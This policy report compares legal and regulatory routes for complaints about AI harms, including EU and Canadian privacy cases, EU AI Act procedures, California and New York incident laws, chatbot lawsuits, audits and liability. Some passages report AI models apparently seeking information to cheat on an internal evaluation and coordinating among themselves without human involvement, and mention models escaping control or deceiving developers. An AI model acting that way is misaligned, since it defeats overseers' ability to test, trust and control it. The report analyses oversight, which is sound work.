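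In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for, among other things, training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI’s €15m fine and it wasn’t even close* (2026), the judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority nine months before Italy issued its decision. OpenAI had registered its Irish company four days after the data breach that prompted the Italian investigation. The court made no finding about the company's motives, but its ruling lets a developer change regulators in the middle of a case.

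### What regulators obtained without deciding the complaints

According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public. Yet regulators got companies to change several products without a final decision. In spring 2023 Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, and within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and added an age check.

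In June 2024 noyb filed 11 complaints about Meta's plan to train AI on its users' public posts, and the same month the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause the plan. Meta resumed nearly a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. But noyb has since lost six of its complaints, and the other five were pending in autumn 2026. In August 2024 the Irish authority also went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop. All eight of noyb's complaints about X were still pending two years later.

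It is hard to say how much the complaints contributed to these changes, since the regulators were already concerned. The most recent example doesn't seem to have started with a complaint. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but have now promised not to. The statement does not name the companies, so their users cannot tell which ones made the promise.

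### Canada's investigation of ChatGPT

In April 2023 Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation after one person complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. A month later the commissioner closed that complaint and replaced it with a broader joint investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators published their findings in May 2026 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*).

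OpenAI disputed the regulators' jurisdiction and, citing security and confidentiality, refused to let them examine its systems. This refusal did not defeat the investigation, whereas similar refusals partly did in the Gamma and Telenor cases. The regulators interviewed employees, tested ChatGPT themselves and relied on OpenAI's own admission that it collected personal information. They only had to show how OpenAI had built the model, not what it had done to a particular person.

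They found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information to train its early models, including details about health, political views and children, and had done so without valid consent. People had no effective way to see, correct or delete what OpenAI held about them. OpenAI's own tests implied that between 20 and 50 per cent of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. It had never tested the accuracy of the early models' statements about people.

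The four regulators applied different laws and reached different conclusions. The federal commissioner considered the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved". The British Columbia and Alberta regulators considered it unresolved, because models built on scraped data still breached their consent rules. Quebec's regulator was satisfied on some points but not on consent.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by retiring the models concerned and using a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. It also accepted further commitments, most with deadlines of three or six months, and must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met them all. This is much better follow-up than most National Contact Points provide.

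The regulators imposed no fine and awarded no compensation. The federal commissioner has no power to do either, and he called for a more modern law in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026). The investigation took three years, and OpenAI replaced the models several times in that period. The new safeguards will protect people whose data OpenAI collects in future, but they do little for the person who complained in 2023.

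### The EU AI Act: complaints about chatbots

Under the EU's AI Act, who can complain depends on whether the complaint is about a general-purpose model or an AI system built on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model, which generates its answers.

Anyone who has grounds to think that a system breaks the Act can complain under Article 85, whether or not it has harmed them. A parent might allege that a chatbot manipulated a child in a way the Act prohibits. The complaint goes to a market surveillance authority, which can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. But the wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, only requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work. The complainant has no right to a reasoned decision, whereas the EU's due diligence directive gives that right to people who raise a concern about a company.

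The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is now the authority for most of the leading developers' own products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment this year gave the office sole responsibility for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. This has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for certain high-risk systems and for some used by banks, courts and police. If a bank turns someone down on an AI system's recommendation, that person may therefore have to complain to a national authority.

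### The EU AI Act: complaints about models

Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act set out the duties of model developers. All of them must document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are the closest to the promises in a safety framework, but ordinary people cannot file a formal complaint about them. Under the instructions for the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, people should not use the form for breaches of these articles.

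A company that builds its own system on somebody else's model can complain about such breaches under Article 89. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. The complaint has to set out the facts and identify the rule that the developer allegedly broke, according to SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*. Such companies may be the first to notice a model's faults. But they depend on the developer for a vital part of their product, so they may prefer to complain privately or switch to another model.

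Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules. An engineer or a campaign group could send evidence to the panel's members, but has no right to make them act on it.

Since August the Commission has been able to act on such complaints and alerts. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No National Contact Point has comparable powers. The Commission has had them for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

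### Why incident reports do not help the injured

Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to health, property or the environment.

The developer itself has to recognise that its model was involved, which may be hard if a customer's product caused the damage. The injured person has no right to see the report or even to learn that it exists. Near misses do not count as serious incidents under this definition, although they provide some of the best warnings in aviation or mining.

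ChatGPT's users will soon also be able to complain under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the act, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026)). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It will then have to assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to public health and children. Users who think OpenAI has failed to do this can complain to a national regulator.

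None of these procedures compensates anyone, so an injured European still has to go to court for compensation. That should get somewhat easier for products sold after 9 December 2026, when new EU product liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product. Under them, people can claim for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, and a judge can order the company to disclose evidence. People cannot claim for a lost job or for discrimination, which are among the more likely harms when employers and banks use AI.

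### Incident reports in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's governor vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that later bills left out some of the vetoed bill's most disputed parts, such as making developers liable for harm.

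| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developer must report an incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |
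| Protection for whistleblowers | For staff who work on severe risks | None beyond general labour law |

Members of the public in California can also report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but few harms qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws mostly require that someone has already died or been injured, or that property has been lost, and that they define a catastrophe as the result of a single incident. In California, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. California would require a report if a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, or deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, but not if a chatbot encouraged a single suicide.

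Outsiders can also ask the attorney general to enforce the rest of the law, including the requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The law improves on the voluntary commitments because a broken promise can now lead to a fine. But $1 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and the fine would go to the state.

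SB 53 may do more through whistleblowers, because employees can see test results and internal arguments that no outside complainant could obtain. An employee responsible for managing severe risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or to federal authorities. If the company retaliates, she can ask a court to stop it and order the company to pay her legal fees. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously within the company and tell them each month how the company has responded. But the protection against retaliation leaves out many colleagues who might notice the same danger.

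### Consumer complaints and lawsuits over chatbots

Anyone in the United States can report a developer to a state attorney general or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC does not resolve individual complaints, but it can use them to decide what to investigate. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new versions of GPT. By July the FTC was investigating the company, but the releases continued. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

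Lawsuits have got further. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. The defendants argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product that could have a defective design. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

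The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They had found months of conversations on his phone in which, they say, ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls a month after the parents sued. Other families have filed similar cases.

These claimants have an advantage that the Myanmar groups lacked in their complaint against Telenor, because a chatbot leaves a transcript that the user or the user's family can often recover. They still have to prove that the conversations caused the death, which is difficult when the person was already unwell. And victims have no transcript if someone else used the model to defraud or attack them.

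Secret settlements also limit what the next family can learn, as they did for the women at Porgera. Garcia's case produced a useful ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, but it set no public benchmark for how much a company should pay, and the court did not decide whether the design was defective.

### Three proposals before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though an earlier version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

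- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act asks the least of developers. Independent organisations would check the models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, and would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before the companies themselves could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast their capabilities grow.

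The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft.

The SAFE AI Act also contains the most important provision for someone seeking a remedy, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That could help a person who never used the model, such as the owner of a computer that an AI agent broke into without being told to. It might not help the victim of a criminal who used a model, because the model would have done what its user intended. Hashim and colleagues describe no procedure in any of the bills for members of the public to complain. They also warn that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months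 to start, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

### Would the EU due diligence directive cover AI developers?

The largest developers should exceed the directive's threshold for foreign companies, €1.5 billion in annual EU turnover, by the time the directive applies in July 2029. Google and Meta exceed it easily. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, and would exceed the threshold if 2.5 per cent of that, roughly $1.7 billion, came from the EU.

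European developers may avoid the directive more easily than American ones. It covers a company based in the EU only if the company also has more than 5,000 employees, and an AI company can earn a great deal with fewer. The French developer Mistral could therefore stay outside the directive at a level of revenue that would cause it to cover a rival from outside the EU.

The directive is quite well suited to the harms caused by making a model. A developer would have to look for abuse of the people who label its training data, some of whom read violent material for low pay, and of the workers who make its chips and build its data centres. The directive could also cover a data centre that used so much water that its neighbours went short. It could cover the use of private data for training too, because it protects the right to privacy and training is part of a developer's own operations.

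The directive is much harder to apply to what people do with the finished model, because it does not extend to a company's customers. If a fraudster uses a model to imitate someone's daughter on the phone, the victim would have to argue that the developer's own operations caused the harm, because it designed and released a model without proper safeguards. That argument seems stronger for AI than for petrol or guns, since a developer often runs the model on its own computers and can refuse a request or close an account. A court might accept it when a chatbot harms its own user. The argument would be considerably weaker if the harm came through another company that built a product on the model and sold it to someone else.

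A Kenyan data labeller may therefore have a better claim under the directive than a European whom the finished model harms.

### Where the gaps are

The table distinguishes between harms that an ordinary person has no clear way to complain about and channels that accept complaints but cannot compensate the complainant.

| Gap | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no channel | A developer releases a model after poor safety tests, but nobody has been hurt yet | A right for ordinary people in the EU to complain about the rules for models, or for Californians to sue |
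| Harm with no channel | A model nearly causes a disaster | In most cases, a duty to report near misses |
| Harm with no channel | A criminal uses a model, and the victim never learns of it | A duty to tell the victim, and access to the developer's logs |
| Channel with no remedy | European data protection authorities | Compensation, and timely decisions |
| Channel with no remedy | Canada's federal privacy commissioner | Power to fine a company or award compensation |
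| Channel with no remedy | Complaints about AI systems under the EU AI Act | Compensation, and a right to a reasoned decision |
| Channel with no remedy | Downstream companies' complaints and expert alerts under the EU AI Act | Any payment to people the model harmed |
| Channel with no remedy | Incident reports in California and New York | Any payment to victims, since penalties go to the state |
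| Channel with no remedy | Complaints to the FTC | A decision on the individual case |

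## Which features would work for frontier AI, and which would not?

Features that depend on a published promise, such as a duty to answer questions or a court order to keep the promise, would transfer quite well to frontier AI developers. Compensation funds and other features that require an injured person would suit everyday harms but could do little about a catastrophe. Leverage is the hardest to reproduce, because no customer has as much power over a developer as clothing brands had over factories in Bangladesh.

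### A skipped test

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test, before every release, whether the new model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. It then releases a model without running the test because a competitor has just overtaken it. The safety report published with the model contains no result for the test. So far nobody has been harmed, but an outside researcher has noticed the missing result, and an employee knows why the test was skipped.

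A real dispute of this kind arose when the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without promised safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI answered that its framework required those safeguards only for models that both posed a high cybersecurity risk and could work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that independence, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The invented case is simpler, because nobody who knew the facts could doubt that the developer had broken its promise.

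The table compares four ways to complain about the skipped test. The times are estimates based on past cases where there are any.

| Route | Who could file | Evidence they could get | Likely time | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP complaint | The researcher, the employee or a campaign group | Public documents, and whatever the developer agrees to share | 12 months on paper, 883 days on the 2025 average | A recommendation to run the test |
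| French-style notice and lawsuit | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Public documents, and whatever the court makes the developer prove | Three months' notice, then one to six years or more | An order to run the test, perhaps with a daily penalty |
| Accord-style contract | The parties to the contract; others could alert the inspector | Test records and interviews with staff | Weeks for an inspection, up to 18 months for a disputed case | A binding award, and the loss of customers |
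| Company-run channel | Employees, and users if the company lets them | Everything, but only for the people who run the channel | Days or weeks | Whatever management accepts |

A National Contact Point (NCP) would be easy to approach but unlikely to change anything in time. The researcher could cite the OECD's 2026 guidance, which advises developers to test their models for weaknesses and to review whether their own commitments are working. But some NCPs reject complaints about harm that has not happened. The American NCP, which would probably get the case, does not decide whether companies followed the Guidelines. By the time an NCP recommended running the test, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

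France's law covers few AI developers, if any, but a legislature could make safety frameworks enforceable in the same way. This route would fit the case well because it does not require a victim. The researcher could compare the framework with the safety report and send a formal notice. The developer would then have three months to run the test, and it probably would, since a test would harm it less than a public defeat in court. Yves Rocher filed its overdue plans within about two months of such a notice, so the notice might achieve more than the lawsuit.

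The weakness is that the developer writes its own promises. California's law requires a large developer to review its framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. But Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically calls for "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The developer could therefore drop the test from its next framework. A good law would at least hold the developer to the promise in force on the day of release.

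No Accord-style contract exists for AI. In such a contract, banks, hospitals and public agencies could promise an independent body to stop using models from any developer that failed an inspection. The inspector would read the test records and find the gap almost at once. Under the Accord's deadlines, the public would learn of it within six weeks. If the customers kept using the model, the independent body could take them to arbitration.

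The company's own channel would be the fastest. *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2021), by UN human rights staff who work on technology, argues that a company's direct response will often be the quickest and most efficient route to a remedy. That is plausible when a user wants a false statement corrected, but here the employee would be complaining to managers who may have decided to skip the test themselves. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. If nobody has that authority, an internal complaint only reaches people who already know about the problem.

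### How AI risk differs from a dangerous factory

The workers at Rana Plaza saw cracks in their own building, but the danger from the skipped test is spread thinly across everyone, so no particular person has an obvious reason or right to complain. That matters because many procedures require complainants to say who they are. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the European Commission requires people who complain about AI to identify themselves so that it can assess their standing, and that only its whistleblower tool is anonymous.

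Policymakers tend to respond to such thinly spread harm with programmes instead of remedies. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy documents, finds that one government roadmap offers training and computing power to people who lack access to AI, because their exclusion has "no perpetrator and no single aggrieved person". A programme may well be the right answer to unequal access, but it would not make a developer run a test.

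Harm from AI may also be irreversible. Compensation works only if someone survives to receive it and the company can afford to pay. The nuclear industry has the same problem. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law, caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can buy. This lets victims collect money quickly, but the cap does not limit the harm itself.

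Some dangers arise before a developer releases a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had apparently sought information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, and had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Less than a month later, OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, because the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. A complaint procedure that starts only after a model's public release would not cover these incidents.

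Only insiders know which tests an AI developer has run, whereas an engineer can see a locked exit. Even an auditor with full access could be fooled, because somebody might switch off a safety feature after the audit or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for outside inspection of AI developers. They describe four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

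Speed may be the greatest difference. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a developer would release about 72 models during an NCP case of average length. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index, and a developer's habit of skipping tests can outlast any one model. Inspections can also fall behind. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

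### Who could do what the clothing brands did?

A factory that lost the brands' orders might have to close. Several groups could threaten an AI developer with a similar loss, but most lack either the power or the motive.

Governments could refuse to buy models from developers that have not passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest rules for health and defence, but concede that not every developer sells to governments. A defence ministry that relies on a model may also be reluctant to give it up over a missing test. But governments also have stronger powers than customers do. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* of 16 June 2026 covered both the launch and the federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so a government can evidently cut off a new model within weeks. Governments have the best combination of power and motive of all the outsiders,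 provided that they set the conditions in advance.

Large business customers want reliable models, because a faulty one can expose them to lawsuits. But each provides only a small part of a leading developer's revenue, and switching models can be costly, so they would have to act together, as the brands did. They also have less reason to care about the skipped test than about errors in their own products, since the victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers. I expect joint pressure from customers would improve reliability much more than it would reduce catastrophic risk.

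Cloud and chip companies could stop a developer faster than anyone else, because it can't train or run a model without their machines. But they have little reason to do so, since they profit from the developer's growth and some have invested in it. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and competes with the developers that rent it, so if it cut off a rival on safety grounds, many people would doubt its motives. Suppliers would be effective only if a law or a prior contract set out when they should act. Complainants could still put some pressure on them through an NCP, because the OECD's guidance also applies to companies that supply AI developers with computing power and money. The ANZ case shows that such a complaint can lead to a payment from a company one step removed from the harm.

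Insurers could in theory reward careful developers with lower premiums. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should make good risk management a condition of full cover, as they do for cyberattacks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that this would turn the best practices into industry standards.

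But insurers are withdrawing from AI risk. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. One reason for caution is that many businesses depend on the same few models. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out that this concentrates risks insurers have not modelled, so a single flaw could produce claims from many clients at once. Insurance may still help with ordinary business losses, but it is a poor check on catastrophic risk because no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes.

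Investors can obtain disclosure, as the coalition that persuaded 14 companies to publish AI principles apparently did. They are less likely to demand a delay, because their returns depend on the developer keeping up with its competitors. The developer skipped the test because of that same competition.

Staff are the most promising group inside a developer. They know what happened, and a company would struggle to replace its best researchers if they resigned together. Some also support outside scrutiny. Employees at leading AI companies have donated to AVERI, an institute for AI audits founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. However, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may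 hide problems from reviewers because they fear retaliation or would profit from a release. One employee can supply the evidence about the skipped test, but forcing a change would probably take many.

### Everyday harms, where the match is close

Suppose an AI system confuses a rental applicant with somebody else and a landlord turns her down. Like the seamstress with unpaid overtime, she has a definite loss, and someone could correct the record, compensate her and change the system. We can learn a lot from the older mechanisms in cases like this.

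People in her position rarely get a remedy now. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 AI incidents recorded in a public database.

| What followed the incident | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Some acknowledgement of the harm | 54% |
| Some effort to establish responsibility | 47% |
| Some reform, such as a change of policy | 28% |
| Any kind of remedy | 15% |
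| Compensation mentioned | 6% |
| Product or feature withdrawn | 4% |

A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels for these responses were right in 87 per cent of the cases that people checked. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it leaves out secret settlements and harms that no journalist noticed. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap between acknowledgement and remedy is too large to be explained by flaws in the method.

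*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the search for redress into four steps: starting a complaint, finding the right office, gathering evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. A tenant may fail at the first step because nobody told her that her landlord used AI. A right to know would therefore help her more than another complaints office would. In IHRB's *Regulating AI is messy* (2024), Lucy Purdon suggests that governments update consumer and product safety laws so that people can seek compensation without relying on data protection law alone.

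*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) proposes that companies set up their own complaint procedures, each overseen by a named officer, because the Act doesn't guarantee compensation. These procedures would handle small claims quickly and cheaply. The lesson from Porgera is that the company should not ask for a waiver in return, and that someone it can't dismiss should hear appeals. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) goes further and argues that people should judge responsible AI by whether those affected can challenge decisions and obtain a remedy. That is a good test for everyday harms, but it would not help much in judging a developer's precautions against a biological attack, because nobody needs a remedy if the precautions work.

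### Which features to copy

| Feature | For everyday harms | For catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standing for employees and outside researchers | Useful when victims do not know that AI was involved | Essential, because there is no victim to complain |
| Duty to answer | Would transfer well | Would transfer well |
| Independent inspectors | Useful for finding patterns, such as bias | Essential, but the methods are immature |
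| Published findings | Would transfer well, and help later claimants | Useful in summary, since some details are dangerous |
| Interim orders | Occasionally useful | Essential, and useless once anyone can download the model |
| Binding arbitration | Good for disputes over money if people can still choose a court | Too slow without emergency powers |
| Compensation funds | Would transfer well | Useful after a limited disaster, no substitute for prevention |

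A duty to answer is probably the easiest improvement. Norwegian companies have three weeks to answer a question about their supply chains. Under a similar rule, the researcher could ask the developer whether it had run the test. California already prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a developer that had skipped the test would have to admit it or risk a fine for lying. The question requires no technical details or access to the model.

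Researchers need protection as well as the right to file complaints. A developer's terms of use may forbid the kind of testing that reveals a dangerous ability, and the developer can suspend researchers who do it anyway. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would shield researchers from lawsuits and suspensions if they tested in good faith and disclosed what they found responsibly. Developers could add this promise to their terms without waiting for a law.

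Independent inspectors would make the biggest difference to the invented case, but how much they could do depends on their mandate. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of possible reviews of whether a developer follows its own framework. In the least demanding, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the developer delays nothing. In the most demanding, the accountants work with AI experts who examine technical systems, and the developer postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only the most demanding kind could have stopped the March release, and only if the reviewers arrived before it. Homewood and colleagues suggest yearly reviews even for this kind, and a yearly review could easily come too late.

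Some evidence suggests that outside checks help. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But developers mostly decide for themselves whether to let outsiders in. An earlier version of California's law would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

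Somebody has to act on published findings. Xiao and colleagues give the example of New York City, where employers that use AI in hiring must publish bias audits but don't have to fix the problems the audits reveal. A developer could likewise disclose that it had skipped the test and keep selling the model.

For that reason, interim orders are the most needed feature in the table for catastrophic risk. A court or regulator could restrict the model to existing customers until the developer ran the test. If the test took two weeks and found nothing, the developer would have lost two weeks of new business, but if it found something, the order might have prevented a disaster. Such an order works only while the developer controls access, because nobody can recall the copies once the developer has published the model's weights.

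Binding arbitration helps the weaker side when that side chooses the procedure or at least has a say in the rules. The Accord's arbitration clause gave the unions a power they had lacked. Extending arbitration from union contracts to consumer contracts needs care, because a clause in a chatbot's terms of use that sends every dispute to private arbitration takes away the user's right to go to court.

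### Who would pay after a disaster?

Kierans and colleagues propose a bargain modelled on the nuclear industry. A federal body would certify developers that documented their safety work and opened it to independent auditors. In return, the law would cap a certified developer's liability at a level tied to insurance. They would prefer mandatory certification but expect the industry to defeat it, so they offer the cap as an inducement. They also want to copy the rule that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by others if its own security was inadequate. A developer could then owe compensation for an attack by a criminal who used its model.

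Under this bargain, if the damage from a disaster exceeded the cap, victims or taxpayers would bear the rest, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. I find their warning more persuasive than the case for the bargain, at least until auditors can check more than they can today. A fund that developers paid into would still give victims quick payments without capping what developers owed beyond it.

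Ordinary negligence law might also apply if skipping the test led to harm. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the owner had still breached the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped the test too.

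### The main objections

Developers can reasonably object that inspectors would see trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. An inspector can read a document on the premises without taking a copy, and publish only a summary. The objection is particularly weak for the skipped test, because the fact that a test was not run is not a trade secret.

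The security objection is more serious. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. A stolen frontier model could do far more damage than stolen bank records. Developers can vet reviewers, log every file they open and give each one access to only part of the system. Some risk would remain, which is a good reason to give deep access to only a few inspectors and to give other complainants only a right to answers.

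An open complaint procedure would also attract frivolous filings, especially now that AI can write them. National Contact Points rejected most of the complaints from individuals that they closed in 2025. An office could quickly dismiss many bad complaints by requiring each complainant to identify the promise and give some evidence that the developer broke it. Vague promises would still cause disputes, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers replace optional clauses with "if this happens, we will do that" commitments, which would make both false accusations and evasions easier to spot.

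Critics have a point that strict rules could make it harder for small companies to compete. OpenAI told Fortune that tighter security for testing and training its models had taken "substantial engineering work", and a start-up may not be able to afford the same. Rules meant to restrain the leading companies could then protect them from challengers. California's legislators responded by raising the revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. Exempting large developers would be harder to defend. Voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for audits and careless companies do not. Fair competition is therefore a reason to make audits compulsory for every developer near the frontier.

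The last objection comes from people who want stricter oversight and fear that governments and companies will use a complaint procedure as a reason not to regulate. Pi and Proctor want redress alongside prevention, and Brundage and colleagues stress that audits need meaningful standards. The invented case supports this worry, because three of the four routes depend on a promise the developer chose to make. If the developer's framework had never mentioned biological weapons, the NCP could still have criticised the developer's precautions in general terms, but the researcher would have had no broken promise to take to a court, an inspector or the company itself.
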